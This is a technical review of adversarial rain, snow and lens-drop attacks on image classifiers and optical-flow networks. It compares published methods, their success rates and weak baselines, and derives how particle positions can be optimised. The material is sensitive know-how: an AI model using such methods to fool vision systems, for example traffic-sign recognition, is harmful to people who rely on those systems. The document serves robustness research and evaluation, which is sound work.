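In an independent comparison of earlier weather attacks, Schmalfuss and colleagues rated Zhai and colleagues' rain three out of three for realism and Kang and colleagues' snow two out of three. They also note that the rain ignores the three-dimensional layout of the scene, so a streak can't pass behind a tree.

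Even realistic rain can hide the object. High success rates are therefore harder to interpret at a density of 0.02 than at 0.001, because the streaks cover more of the picture.

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the generator simply adds the rain to the photograph, without accounting for refraction or the lighting in the scene.

Adding streaks to an image always brightens what is behind them. The main alternative is alpha blending, in which a streak partly covers the background. For a streak of brightness 0.8 and opacity 0.3 over a dark background of 0.1, adding gives 0.34 and blending gives 0.31. Over a bright background of 0.9, adding gives 1.14, which is clipped to white, while blending gives 0.87, slightly darker than the background. Schmalfuss and colleagues support both methods in their renderer and found that added particles disturbed motion estimators more than blended ones. If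 the same holds for classifiers, adding somewhat exaggerates the rain's effect.

The missing lighting matters most in very bright or very dark scenes. The noise values lie between 0.7 and 1.0 whether the photograph shows noon or midnight, although rain at night is nearly invisible away from a lamp. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026), which makes realistic rain pictures and is not an attack, adapts the transparency of its streaks to the overall brightness of the scene so that bright scenes don't become overexposed. It builds the rain from several layers, each with its own range of distances. The streaks get longer as the rain gets heavier, and their angle stays within 5 degrees of a nearly vertical line.

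The attack does not link its factors in this way. Its optimiser chooses a slant and length that reduce the classifier's accuracy, whatever the amount of rain. Some of the resulting combinations may well be ones that real storms rarely produce, and the limits on the separate factors do not exclude them.

*WeatherReasonSeg* (2026), a test of image-analysis models in bad weather, describes how dense streaks in heavy rain overlap and act like thin fog, which lowers the contrast of the whole scene. The streak generator leaves the pixels between its streaks unchanged, so at high densities it omits an effect of real rain that could make classification harder. Not all of its simplifications, therefore, exaggerate the effect of rain.

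Refraction is probably the least serious of the three omissions. A real drop bends light from a wide part of the scene, like a small lens, but a streak a pixel or two wide can show little of that detail. The streak's brightness still depends on its surroundings, but that is again a matter of lighting.

### Rain in three dimensions

Schmalfuss and colleagues remove several of these simplifications. Their particles have three-dimensional positions, look smaller when farther away and disappear behind objects. To keep this occlusion differentiable, they compare each particle's distance with the scene's distance at that point and fade the particle out smoothly where the two are close.

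The optimiser adjusts each particle's colour, transparency and position, while the particle's shape and basic motion stay fixed. The attacker needs the camera's position and a depth map, which gives the distance of everything in the picture. The film frames used in the tests include both, which ordinary photographs in a classification test set lack. The attack shows that realistic rain can be tuned with gradients, but it has only been aimed at motion estimators, so there are no results for classifiers.

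### A 2026 rain attack on CLIP classifiers

In *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) returned to attacking classifiers, this time a newer kind called CLIP models. These turn pictures and phrases into vectors of the same length and choose the label whose phrase has the vector closest to the picture's. They need no training on the particular list of labels.

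This generator has far fewer controls than Zhai and colleagues' does. Six numbers set the rain's intensity, density, streak length, streak width, direction and blur. The generator draws the rain at several scales and adds the layers together to imitate drops at different distances. Because the optimiser adjusts only these six numbers, it cannot change a streak pixel by pixel, but it can change the density, which the older attack uses only as a limit.

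The attack runs in two stages. In the first, the rain pattern is fixed and the optimiser chooses only how strongly to mix it in:

x₁ = (1 − w) · x + w · R, with w between 0.02 and 0.7

In the second stage, w stays fixed and the optimiser tunes the six rain numbers together with a set of imaginary lamps. Each lamp is a soft round spot of light with its own position, brightness and radius. Together they form a light map L, and the program multiplies the rainy picture by

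G = 0.5 · L + 0.5

The attack also darkens the photograph between the streaks. Mixing with w = 0.3 lowers a pixel there from 0.8 to 0.56. Far from any lamp, L is close to 0 and G is close to 0.5, so the pixel falls further, to about 0.28. Penalties in the objective keep the average of G near a chosen level and discourage very bright spots, but the attack can still darken large parts of the picture. Other penalties discourage changes to the picture's structure.

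In the second stage, Hu and colleagues use CMA-ES, an algorithm that needs no gradients, because the rain parameters affect the picture in jumps. It tries a group of settings, scores them and draws the next group from around the best ones. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights but does need its similarity score for every label, which a service that returns only its top answer doesn't provide. Larger groups worked better up to a size of 15, after which the gains levelled off.

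The attack was tested on 300 photographs from 30 categories. The last two columns show the drop in accuracy when a part of the attack was left out.

| Classifier | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Full drop | Drop without lamps | Drop without multi-scale rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 35% | 62 | 36 | 12 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 42% | 56 | 45 | 17 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 58% | 40 | 31 | 13 |
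| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 54% | 39 | 27 | 20 |

The rain causes most of the drop in accuracy on every model, but the lamps account for 9 to 26 points of it, so the headline figures overstate the effect of rain alone. Hu and colleagues write that the lighting mainly affects larger models, but in their results the lamps have the most effect on ViT-B/16, the smallest of the four, and the least on ViT-G/14, the largest. On OpenAI's CLIP, an earlier attack that changes only the lighting cut accuracy to 51%, slightly lower than rain and lamps together did.

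Comparing the first stage with the full attack gives a rough idea of how much shaping the rain adds. On Meta-CLIP, tuning only the strength of a fixed rain pattern fooled the model on at most 12.7% of images, while the success rate after both stages reached 57.7%. The first stage isn't a clean baseline, because it has its own penalty for changing the picture too much. The main comparison uses three light or shadow attacks as baselines and doesn't include random rain from the same generator.

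The same pictures, without further tuning, also misled models that answer questions about images. The share of correct answers from LLaVA-1.5, which uses OpenAI's CLIP to process images, fell from 68% to 38%, as judged by GPT-4o.

The gap between 98.6% success on Inception v3 and these smaller drops does not show that newer classifiers resist rain better. Zhai and colleagues had gradients and thousands of kernel weights to work with, while Hu and colleagues had neither. The models Hu and colleagues attacked also had far fewer labels to confuse than the 1,000 of an ImageNet classifier. A fair comparison would test the same generator on both kinds of model, with the same rain density and the same kind of access.

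## Can an attacker choose where the flakes and drops fall?

The benchmark snow attack places flakes at random and optimises only the brightness of each one. The streak attack of Zhai and colleagues tunes a displacement that shifts all the streaks together. Hu and colleagues tune the rain's density and slant, not where each drop lands. An attacker who could choose positions should need fewer particles, because a flake over a dog's face probably affects a classifier more than a flake over the lawn. But position is harder to tune than brightness. Some researchers have built renderers that supply gradients for positions, and others try many positions without using gradients.

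### Why position is harder to tune than brightness

Suppose a program adds flakes to a photograph x:

x′(u) = x(u) + Σ_i a_i · k(u − p_i)

Here u is a pixel, a_i is the brightness of flake i and p_i is the position of its centre. The function k is the flake's shape, a small bump that is zero beyond some radius. Let g(u) be the gradient of the loss with respect to pixel u of the finished picture. The chain rule gives

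∂L/∂a_i = Σ_u g(u) · k(u − p_i)

∂L/∂p_i = −a_i · Σ_u g(u) · ∇k(u − p_i)

Both formulas get simpler with a map S(p) = Σ_u g(u) · k(u − p), which is the pixel gradient blurred by the flake's shape:

∂L/∂a_i = S(p_i)

∂L/∂p_i = a_i · ∇S(p_i)

S is a map over the picture, with high values where an extra flake would raise the loss. The brightness gradient is the value of S at the flake's position. The position gradient is the slope of S there, multiplied by the flake's brightness.

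Both sums contain only the pixels under the flake, since k is zero everywhere else. The height at that one point is enough to decide whether the flake should get brighter or dimmer, but not to find the best position. A flake five pixels wide gives the optimiser no information about a much higher hill forty pixels away, so the flake climbs the nearest hill and stops there, however low it is. Because of the factor a_i, a faint flake hardly moves and a flake of zero brightness doesn't move at all.

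If a flake with brightness 0.5 is centred at position 5.3 in a row of pixels, the program splits its brightness between the two nearest pixels in proportion to closeness, so pixel 5 gets 0.35 and pixel 6 gets 0.15. If the loss gradients at these pixels are 1 and 3, the flake's brightness gradient is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6, and its position gradient is 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. Moving the flake 0.2 pixels to the right gives each pixel 0.25 and raises the loss by about 0.2. A gradient of 50 at pixel 9 would not change the flake's brightness or position gradient, although pixel 9 would be by far the best place for the flake.

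If the flake has a hard edge, it covers each pixel fully or not at all. Its centre rounds to pixel 5 for every position between 4.5 and 5.5, so the picture doesn't change in that range and the position gradient is zero, even though a jump to pixel 6 would triple the flake's effect on the loss. The same happens to a white disc with a sharp rim, because a tiny shift changes no pixel until the rim crosses a pixel's centre, and then that pixel flips. A useful position gradient needs soft edges, or a renderer that shares each flake between neighbouring pixels.

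### Choosing locations through brightness

An attacker can avoid position gradients by drawing many flakes at fixed places and tuning only their brightness. Flakes with brightness a_i raise the loss by approximately Σ a_i · S(p_i), so the optimiser puts the brightness where S is high. For three flakes with S values of 0, 3 and 4 and a limit of 1 on the norm of the brightnesses, the best brightnesses under L2 are 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Under L1 they are 0, 0 and 1, because each unit of brightness raises the loss most where S is highest. The 2023 benchmark snow uses L2, so it favours good locations without putting all the brightness on the best one.

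The attacker's control over where flakes fall depends on the number of candidate flakes. If a program scatters them at random at 5 per 1,000 pixels, the nearest one to any chosen point is about 7 pixels away on average, which is too far for a small flake to cover the point. Putting a candidate on every pixel would solve this, but under an L2 limit the attack would then spread faint brightness over much of the picture, which would look more like haze than snow. The attacker would also need to limit the number of visible flakes.

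### Moving particles with gradients

The first attack to give every snowflake its own adjustable position targeted motion estimation, not classification. *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* introduced the renderer in 2022, and Schmalfuss and colleagues extended it to rain, sparks and fog in 2023. The attacks are aimed at optical-flow networks, which estimate how far each pixel has moved between two consecutive video frames, and try to make them predict no motion.

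The program scatters 3,000 particles at random through the three-dimensional scene. Each has a starting point P, a fall m between the two frames, and two offsets, δ₁ and δ₂, which the optimiser can change. The centre of the particle lands at

frame 1: Proj( P + δ₁ )

frame 2: Proj( T(P + δ₁) + m + δ₂ )

where Proj turns a point in the scene into a point in the image and T accounts for the movement of the camera. The centre usually falls between pixels, and the program interpolates the flake's picture onto the pixel grid, much as in the example above, which makes the position differentiable.

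The renderer fades particles out smoothly behind objects by multiplying each one by a visibility of 1 / (1 + exp(β(d − D))), where d is the particle's distance from the camera and D is the distance of the scene at that point. The attack uses β = 30 to compute gradients, so a particle 0.1 units in front of a wall is 95% visible and one 0.1 units behind it is 5% visible. It uses β = 250 to render the pictures, which makes the transition nearly all or nothing.

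The optimiser minimises

(mean distance of the predicted motion from zero) + (α / n) · Σ ( ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² ) / d

over n particles, with α = 1,000. The second term keeps particles near their random starting points. Dividing by d lets distant flakes move further, because the same shift looks smaller from far away. The 2023 attack runs 750 steps of Adam, a standard gradient optimiser, and also adjusts each particle's colour and transparency.

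The 2022 experiments measured how far the predicted motion stayed from zero, in pixels, so a lower number means a stronger attack. They used Sintel, a dataset of animated film frames with depth and camera data. For GMA, an accurate network, random snow gave 12.25. Tuning only the transparency of the flakes gave 11.98, tuning only the first offset gave 5.76, and tuning both offsets gave 4.41. Tuning transparency along with both offsets did not help further (4.42). The first offset matters more than the second because it moves the flake in both frames. The attack was also stronger with more flakes, as the distance fell from 8.56 with 1,000 flakes to 2.29 with 5,000.

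The damaging positions were mostly specific to one network. Snow tuned on two other networks scored 10.33 and 10.67 on GMA, only a little stronger than random snow. On SpyNet, an older and less accurate network, transferred snow was about as effective as random snow (13.80 and 13.44, compared with 13.29).

In 2023 Schmalfuss and colleagues compared six networks and switched their score to the average change in the predicted motion, where higher means more damage. PCFA, the strongest earlier attack, changes pixels freely under an L2 limit.

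| Network | Random snow | Optimised snow | Added by tuning | PCFA pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 16.83 | 4.88 | 11.77 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 10.29 | 16.28 | 5.99 | 13.82 |
| SpyNet | 6.75 | 9.94 | 3.19 | 7.83 |
| RAFT | 5.03 | 10.32 | 5.29 | 12.96 |
| GMA | 4.14 | 9.85 | 5.71 | 12.83 |
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 7.10 | 3.83 | 14.68 |

Tuning doubled the damage on the three accurate networks at the bottom of the table and raised it by about half on the others.

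Both papers stress that the networks that best withstand small pixel changes do worst against snow. FlowFormer and FlowNet2 fit this pattern well. FlowFormer is the worst of the six against PCFA and the best against snow, while FlowNet2 is second best against PCFA and the worst against snow. The other four fit less well. SpyNet is the most robust against PCFA but scores about the same as GMA and RAFT under snow. FlowNetCRobust, which was designed to resist attacks, does badly against both.

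Much of the reversal also appears before any tuning. Random snow already disturbs FlowNet2 almost four times as much as FlowFormer, and tuning adds a similar amount to both. So the ranking reflects how these networks handle snow in general more than the effect of well-chosen positions. Schmalfuss and colleagues plausibly suggest that accurate networks detect individual flakes as small moving objects, while coarser ones spread the flakes' motion over large areas of the picture. The predicted motion for RAFT and FlowFormer does show small circles where the flakes are.

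### How far the particles move

One of the 2023 experiments compared position with colour, using grey particles and 115 frame pairs. Tuning only the two offsets did more damage than tuning only colour and transparency on RAFT (8.27 against 7.39) and GMA (9.42 against 8.99). The two approaches were about equal on FlowNet2, and tuning colour and transparency did more damage on the other three networks.

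Tuning everything at once produced a weaker attack than tuning only colour and transparency on those same three networks. A perfect optimiser would never do worse with more settings to tune, because it could leave the extra ones unchanged. The learning rate probably explains the result. It was 0.001 in runs that tuned only colour and transparency, but 0.00001 for all settings in every run that included positions, so the colours probably barely changed when everything was tuned together.

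The same small learning rate limits how far the particles move. Adam usually changes a setting by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so 750 steps shift a particle by roughly 0.0075 units along each axis of the scene, while a snowflake falls 0.2 units between the frames. This fits the pictures from Schmalfuss and colleagues, where the tuned particles are almost where they started. Their optimiser moves flakes slightly and does not gather them over the important parts of the picture. These small shifts can double the damage, but the experiments do not show how much an attacker could do by rearranging the flakes entirely.

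The results for rain resemble those for snow, with tuned rain scoring 9.53 on RAFT and 21.95 on FlowNet2. But tuned fog, which the program draws with only 60 large clouds, scored 0.92 on RAFT, while random fog scored 3.59 on a larger set of frames. The different frames can't fully explain this gap, since tuned snow scored about the same on both sets. The optimiser pulls the predicted motion towards zero rather than directly maximising the change, so it can sometimes undo part of the damage done by random weather.

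Nobody can control where real snowflakes fall, so Schmalfuss and colleagues present the attack as a worst-case test for developers. Tuning the snow for the Sintel test frames can take several days on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card.

### Training on random snow

Schmalfuss and colleagues also retrained RAFT with random snow added to none, half or all of the frames in one part of its training data. The scores are again the average change in predicted motion. The random columns come from the Sintel test frames and the tuned columns from the 115 training pairs, so only comparisons within a column are reliable.

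| Training frames with snow | Random snow | Tuned snow | Random rain | Tuned rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.19 | 9.93 | 3.60 | 8.02 |
| Half | 0.91 | 3.76 | 1.66 | 5.96 |
| All | 0.83 | 3.48 | 1.37 | 5.61 |

Training RAFT on untuned snow cut the damage from tuned snow by more than 60%. It helped less against tuned rain, which was not in the training data, and not at all against fog. With snow on half the training frames, RAFT's error on ordinary frames fell slightly, from 3.167 to 3.155 on the harder version of the Sintel test, and it also fell on the easier version and on KITTI, a set of real driving scenes. With snow on every training frame, the error on the harder version rose to 3.384. Adding snow to half the frames takes far less computing time than adversarial training usually does, and it avoids the loss of ordinary accuracy that adversarial training often causes. However,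 the training snow and the test snow both had 3,000 particles, so the experiment did not test other densities.

### A fixed pattern against chosen pixels

An attacker without gradients has to test positions one by one. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 possible positions for one drop and about 10⁷⁶ combinations for 20 identical drops, so the attacker needs some way to shrink the search.

In *fakeWeather*, Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues (2022) place flakes and drops by fixed rules, without any search. They based the rules on photographs of rain, snow and hail on camera lenses. The rules depend only on image size, so all images of the same size get the same snow, rain or hail mask. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or even its outputs. A snowflake is one near-white pixel. The snow mask has flakes on every second row, mostly three pixels apart, with more left out near the top and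 bottom of the image because the snow in the photographs looked densest around the horizon. For the 32-by-32 images of CIFAR-10, the rules produce 151 flakes, about 15% of all pixels. Raindrops come in small clumps and lines, and a hailstone covers eight pixels.

Marchisio and colleagues tested 200 images on three networks and compared their masks with an earlier attack that changes one, three or five pixels. The earlier attack picks the pixels and their colours by an evolutionary search that queries the model many times. The first row below gives each network's ordinary error on the full test set.

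| Share of images misclassified | LeNet-5 | ResNet-32 | CapsNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 25.1% | 7.7% | 20.2% |
| Snow mask | 75.5% | 79.5% | 30% |
| Rain mask | 72% | 67% | 36% |
| Hail mask | 82.5% | 78.5% | 63% |
| 1 chosen pixel | 63% | 34% | 19% |
| 3 chosen pixels | 92% | 79% | 39% |
| 5 chosen pixels | 93% | 79% | 36% |

Three well-chosen pixels do as much damage to ResNet-32 as 151 pixels on a fixed grid. That is good evidence that choosing matters, although the earlier attack also chooses colours, and the two kinds of attack may not count errors in the same way. (One chosen pixel on CapsNet scores below the network's ordinary error, which can't happen if the rate includes images that the network already got wrong, except through the luck of the sample.)

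The reported success rates of 30% to 82.5% somewhat overstate the masks' effect, because Marchisio and colleagues count every misclassified image, including those the network gets wrong without any weather. CapsNet's 30% under snow is only about ten points above its ordinary error rate. The images are also just 32 pixels wide, so a one-pixel flake is equivalent to a seven-pixel flake on a 224-pixel image. When Schmalfuss and colleagues rated earlier weather attacks for realism, they gave this one zero out of three.

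### One snow patch on a traffic sign

With only one large particle to place, an attacker can try every position. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* covers part of a sign with one patch of snow. The program traces the sign's outline to get a mask of permitted positions and sizes the patch in proportion to the mask. It tries each position at several rotations and keeps the image on which the classifier is most confident of a wrong label. The researchers call this a black-box attack, but the attacker must be able to query the model many times and see its confidence score each time.

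The target is LISA-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers that classifies American road signs. The researchers combined five signs from Google Street View with nine snow patches from three image generators. Of the 45 combinations, 43 fooled the network, and the two that did not were both on the Yield sign. The network had labelled all five clean signs correctly, with confidence between 68% and 95%.

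The wrong labels depended more on the sign than on the patch. With all nine patches, the network classified the Merge sign as a pedestrian crossing, with over 96% confidence, and the pedestrian crossing sign as "Stop Ahead". It classified the Stop sign as a speed limit sign with six patches and as a Yield sign with two. This suggests that the network relies mainly on a few areas of each sign and that covering them has a predictable effect.

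The search took about 95 minutes per patch on the Stop sign and about 12 on the Merge sign. To speed it up, the researchers ran a full search for the first patch and then shrank the mask around the best position for the others. With the mask at a quarter of its original size, the time fell by about 87% on the Stop sign and 90% on the Turn Right sign. They report only how long the faster search took, so it isn't clear how many of its patches still fooled the network.

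The experiment has no control with randomly placed patches. A patch of that size might fool LISA-CNN in many positions, so the choice of position may matter little. Five signs and one small network are also a narrow basis for a claim about traffic-sign recognition in general.

### Drops on the camera lens

A falling flake adds light to the picture, but a drop on the lens blurs whatever lies behind it, so the attacker removes detail without adding a pattern. The lens-drop attack *AdvRain* draws each drop as a circle joined to an oval, blurs the pixels inside and distorts them like a fish-eye lens. A drop whose centre overlaps another drop merges with it.

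The attacker in *AdvRain* adds drops one at a time:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM map, which uses the network's internal gradients to highlight the regions that most influence its decision.
2. Pick a number of random positions inside those regions.
3. Draw a drop at each of them in turn and measure the classifier's accuracy.
4. Keep the position with the lowest accuracy and repeat for the next drop.

Adding drops one at a time replaces a search over 10⁷⁶ combinations with a short series of small searches, but an early drop never moves once placed. The map shortens the search further. If one position in twenty is damaging, 59 random tries give a 95% chance of hitting at least one. If the map narrows the search to regions where one position in four is damaging, 11 tries are enough. Making the map requires access to the network's internals, so this is not a pure black-box attack, even though the search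 itself uses only accuracy.

The same drops have to work on every image of a class, such as all photographs of parrots, which is harder than optimising drops for each image separately. The tests used VGG-19, an image classifier from 2014, on ImageNet photographs, and ResNet-34 on Caltech-101, a collection with 101 kinds of object. Both score 100% without drops, so the test set evidently contains only images that the networks classify correctly. The last column below assumes round, non-overlapping drops with a radius of 10 pixels.

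| Drops | VGG-19 accuracy | ResNet-34 accuracy | Share of image under drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% | 81% | 6% |
| 20 | 59% | 69% | 13% |
| 30 | 46% | 50% | 19% |
| 40 | 39% | 43% | 25% |

With 20 drops, increasing the drop radius from 10 to 15 pixels cut VGG-19's accuracy from 59% to 37%, but it also more than doubled the area under the drops. Accuracy varied widely between classes. With 40 drops, it was 4% on Walker hounds, which resemble ImageNet's many other dog breeds, and 60% on parrots.

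The most direct evidence on placement in *AdvRain* is a single example with three arrangements of drops. A random arrangement lowered accuracy by 3 points, another that the search had not selected lowered it by 23, and the selected one lowered it by 60. Because the two unselected arrangements differ by 20 points, one random arrangement is a poor baseline. A proper test would draw a few hundred at random and compare the selected one with the whole spread. *AdvRain* also compares its drops with the *fakeWeather* masks at equal structural similarity, a measure of how much a picture's visible structure has changed. The drops fooled the network on 65% of ImageNet pictures and the masks on 37%, though the masks were designed for much smaller images.

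*PerturbationDrive* (2026), a framework for testing driver-assistance systems, simulates drops and flakes that stick to the lens and slide across it. They normally start at random places, but one variant starts them in the regions that matter most to the model. They then drift at random, and the framework doesn't search for the worst path.

In *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the attacker controls the drops' positions only indirectly. The paper trains a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce realistic pictures while another learns to spot fakes, on 1,119 pairs of photographs with and without real drops. The trained generator adds drops to a clean photograph based on a list of 64 random numbers, which together determine the drops' positions, sizes and shapes. An attacker with access to the classifier's gradients adjusts these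 numbers, starting from up to 25 random lists and taking 10 steps from each. An attacker without gradients draws random lists and keeps one that fools the classifier.

With gradients, the attack fooled six classifiers on an average of 88.4% of 1,000 test images, against 98.2% for a standard pixel attack with an L∞ limit of 16/255. Without gradients, it averaged 56.4%, against 34.7% for the best pixel attack. This second comparison isn't fair, although Liu and colleagues treat it as a clear win. They tested their drops directly on the target and could try again after a failure, while the pixel attacks were tuned on a different network and got one attempt.

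During training, this generator was also rewarded for raising the loss of a ResNet-50, up to a set level, so random draws from it already lean towards damaging drops. Five draws were enough to fool a ResNet-50 on 51.2% of images. The pictures still looked realistic by a statistical measure, since their distance from one set of real raindrop photographs was only 2% greater than the distance between two sets of real ones. Raising the target loss made the drops more effective but less realistic.

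Adversarial training on pixel changes did not help against these drops. An attack that used no gradients fooled an Inception-ResNet-v2 trained this way on 52.4% of images, and the ordinary version on 47.6%. Training on the drops themselves helped. Liu and colleagues attacked half of the training images afresh in each pass over the data, and the success rate against a ResNet-50 fell from 64.5% to 29.0%, while the model's accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to 73.4%. On two sets of traffic signs, the success rate fell from about 70% to about 20%, and clean accuracy rose slightly.

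These experiments can't separate the effect of location from that of size and shape, because the 64 numbers control all of them together. Liu and colleagues found that the drops shift the regions the classifier relies on, even when the object remains complete and clear to a person. This suggests that location matters, but a test that kept the size and number of drops fixed and changed only their positions would be more convincing.

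## Does optimised snow or rain do more damage than random snow or rain?

Random snow and rain fool classifiers too, so the success rate of an optimised attack means little unless it is compared with the damage from random particles. Zhai and colleagues made the most direct comparison for classifiers, on the same 1,000 photographs that they used to test streak density. They took random rain from an existing collection of rendered streaks and, at two densities, matched it to the optimised rain so that both covered the same area of the picture. The optimiser used the gradients of Inception v3 only, and the other three networks classified the finished pictures.

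| Share of images misclassified | Random rain, lower density | Optimised rain, lower density | Random rain, higher density | Optimised rain, higher density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (attacked) | 39.3% | 81.5% | 45.5% | 98.6% |
| Inception v4 | 38.5% | 46.7% | 43.2% | 54.3% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 36.4% | 41.8% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| Xception | 38.8% | 53.0% | 44.0% | 62.5% |

Optimised rain fooled Inception v3 on about twice as many images as random rain did. Inception v3 misclassifies 4.1% of these photographs without rain. At the higher density, random rain raised the error rate by about 41 percentage points, and optimising the rain raised it by another 53.

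### Equal area does not mean equal brightness

To measure area, Zhai and colleagues reduced each rain layer to a binary map that marks each pixel as rain or no rain. Suppose two layers cover the same 5,000 pixels, and one adds 0.1 to each pixel while the other adds 0.3. Their binary maps are identical, but the second layer changes the picture three times as much under the L1 and L2 norms. Matching area therefore matches only the L0 norm. An optimiser that can brighten its streaks up to a cap is likely to do so, and the random streaks need not be as bright. Zhai and colleagues conclude that their attack's advantage comes from the learned rain factors and not from a larger amount of rain, but an equal-area test can't establish that.

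Two of their other results suggest that they are mostly right anyway. When they lowered the cap on the kernel weights from 0.3 to 0.05, the optimised rain still fooled Inception v3 on 82.3% of images. A weight of 0.05 adds at most 13 of the 255 brightness levels to a pixel, unless copies of a drop overlap there. Random streaks covering a similar area were probably brighter than that, and they fooled the network on 45.5%. (The formula caps the weights only from above, so this argument assumes that the optimiser didn't use large negative weights to draw dark streaks.)

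The transfer to Inception v4 also suggests that most of the extra damage from optimised rain comes from fitting the streaks to one particular network. Random rain hurts Inception v4 about as much as Inception v3, so the two seem similarly sensitive to rain in general. Both networks were tested on the same optimised pictures, with the same brightness, slant and streak length, but the advantage over random rain was 53 points on Inception v3 and 11 on Inception v4. On Xception it was 19 points, the largest of the three unseen networks. Brightness and all other general properties of the rain therefore account for perhaps 10 to 20 of the 53 points.

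### Rain tuned to transfer

An attacker who can't see the target may do much better than these 11 points. The optimised rain in the table uses a standard gradient method with momentum, in which each step also depends on the direction of earlier steps. Zhai and colleagues also combined their rain with two methods designed for transfer. One randomly resizes and pads the picture before each gradient step, and the other smooths the gradient so that the result depends less on exact pixel positions. Both make the attack less dependent on quirks of the network used to optimise it.

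| Share of images misclassified | Random rain | Optimised, momentum only | Optimised, random resizing | Optimised, smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 43.2% | 54.3% | 76.4% | 79.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 41.6% | 50.1% | 69.5% | 74.3% |
| Xception | 44.0% | 62.5% | 74.2% | 66.2% |

Tuned rain's advantage over random rain is now 22 to 37 points on networks the attacker never saw. Success on Inception v3 itself hardly changed, at 98.5% and 98.8%. So the small gap on Inception v4 is partly due to the choice of optimiser, and tuned rain does transfer to other networks.

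Zhai and colleagues also tried the momentum version on three adversarially trained networks and fooled them on 59% to 68% of images, more than on the unseen ordinary networks. They give no random-rain figures for these three. It's quite possible that the networks are simply bad at handling streaks. Random rain would then also do well against them, and tuning would account for little of the success rate.

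### Snow tuned on one network and shown to another

For snow, the oldest evidence is the pair of pictures from 2019, in which the flakes grew fainter during optimisation. Kang and colleagues take this to show that light tuned snow exposes a model's weaknesses better than heavy random snow does. If this holds generally, extra brightness can't explain why tuned snow does more damage. But they show only one example, and they don't report average brightness before and after tuning or accuracy under random snow for a whole test set.

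Kaufmann and colleagues report the accuracy of four networks on 1,000 test images with random snow. They also optimised snow against each network and tested it on the other three.

| Accuracy | No snow | Random snow | Snow tuned on another network | Snow tuned on this network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 74.8% | 29.2% to 38.1% | 3.1% |
| ViT-small (a vision transformer) | 78.5% | 78.6% | 44.2% to 55.5% | 0.8% |
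| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 82.1% | 81.4% | 63.6% to 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Swin-small, trained on L∞ pixel attacks | 71.1% | 71.7% | 45.0% to 48.4% | 3.4% |

Random snow changed accuracy by less than one point on every network. Snow tuned on a different network from the one it was tested on lowered accuracy by 16 to 46 points more than random snow did, a much larger advantage than optimised rain had over random rain with the momentum method. Snow tuned on the Swin network, the only one of the four with adversarial training, did the most damage to each of the other three.

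These numbers probably overstate the benefit of optimising the snow, though. Random snow here means the attack's random starting point, and Kaufmann and colleagues don't report how bright it is compared with the finished attack. If the starting flakes lie well inside the limit of 15 and the tuned flakes reach it, the tuned pictures contain more snow. The random snow hardly affects four different networks, so it must be very light. The random rain of Zhai and colleagues raised error by about 41 points, so the two groups use "random" for very different amounts of weather, and the measured benefit of tuning depends heavily on that amount.

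### The worst of several random draws

All of these comparisons also unfairly favour the optimiser, because it gets many tries at each image and random weather gets one. The streak attack runs for 20 steps and returns whichever of the 20 pictures had the highest loss, so it would have some advantage even if its gradients were useless.

A fairer baseline draws k random snowfalls for each image and counts the model as fooled if any of them works. If each draw fools the model with probability p, independently of the others, then

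P(at least one of k draws succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each random snowfall independently has a probability p = 0.1 of fooling the classifier, the probability that at least one of k = 20 snowfalls fools it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 0.88. A model with 90% accuracy under random snow could therefore have 12% accuracy under the worst of 20 random snowfalls, without any optimisation.

The formula applies to one image at a time, and images differ. The table below shows three invented test sets. In each, a single random snowfall fools the model on 10% of images on average.

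| Share of images fooled | 1 draw | 5 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image has p = 0.1 | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| Half the images have p = 0.2, the rest 0 | 10% | 34% | 49% |
| A tenth of the images always fail, the rest never | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Accuracy under one random draw can't distinguish between these cases, so researchers have to run all k draws to find the worst-of-k score.

Zhai and colleagues did not compare optimised rain with the worst of several random showers. Random rain had a 45.5% success rate, and if every photograph were equally easy to fool, seven random draws would be enough to reach 98.6%, the figure for optimised rain. Photographs surely differ, and some may survive any number of random showers. But the optimised attack used 20 steps, each of which needs a gradient as well as a prediction, so matching its computation would mean taking the worst of at least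 20 random showers for each photograph.

Liu and colleagues ran something close to a worst-of-k test with real water. They sprayed drops on a sheet of glass, held it between a camera and a computer screen showing one test image, and moved the glass about for five seconds. They counted the image as a success if any frame of the video fooled the classifier, which happened for more than half of the images. This is the share of images misclassified in at least one frame, though they present it as an estimate of how often real drops mislead a classifier. At 30 frames a second, each clip would contain 150 frames. If the frames were independent and the images equally vulnerable, a failure rate of 0.5% per frame would be enough to fool the classifier at least once in half of the clips. Neighbouring frames are far from independent, so the true rate per frame is probably higher, but we can't tell from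 this experiment by how much.

The same reasoning applies to their simulated drops, which fooled a ResNet-50 on 51.2% of images within five random draws. If all images were equally vulnerable, one draw would succeed about 13% of the time. Because some images are easier to fool than others, the average success rate for one draw must be somewhat higher.

### Why more random tries don't replace the gradient

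Kaufmann and colleagues found that accuracy was 74.1% under random search and 7.2% under gradient search, even though random search's 1,000 predictions per image probably took more compute than a 100-step gradient attack. Both figures are averages over the paper's eight attacks. The paper gives no separate figure for snow and doesn't name the model.

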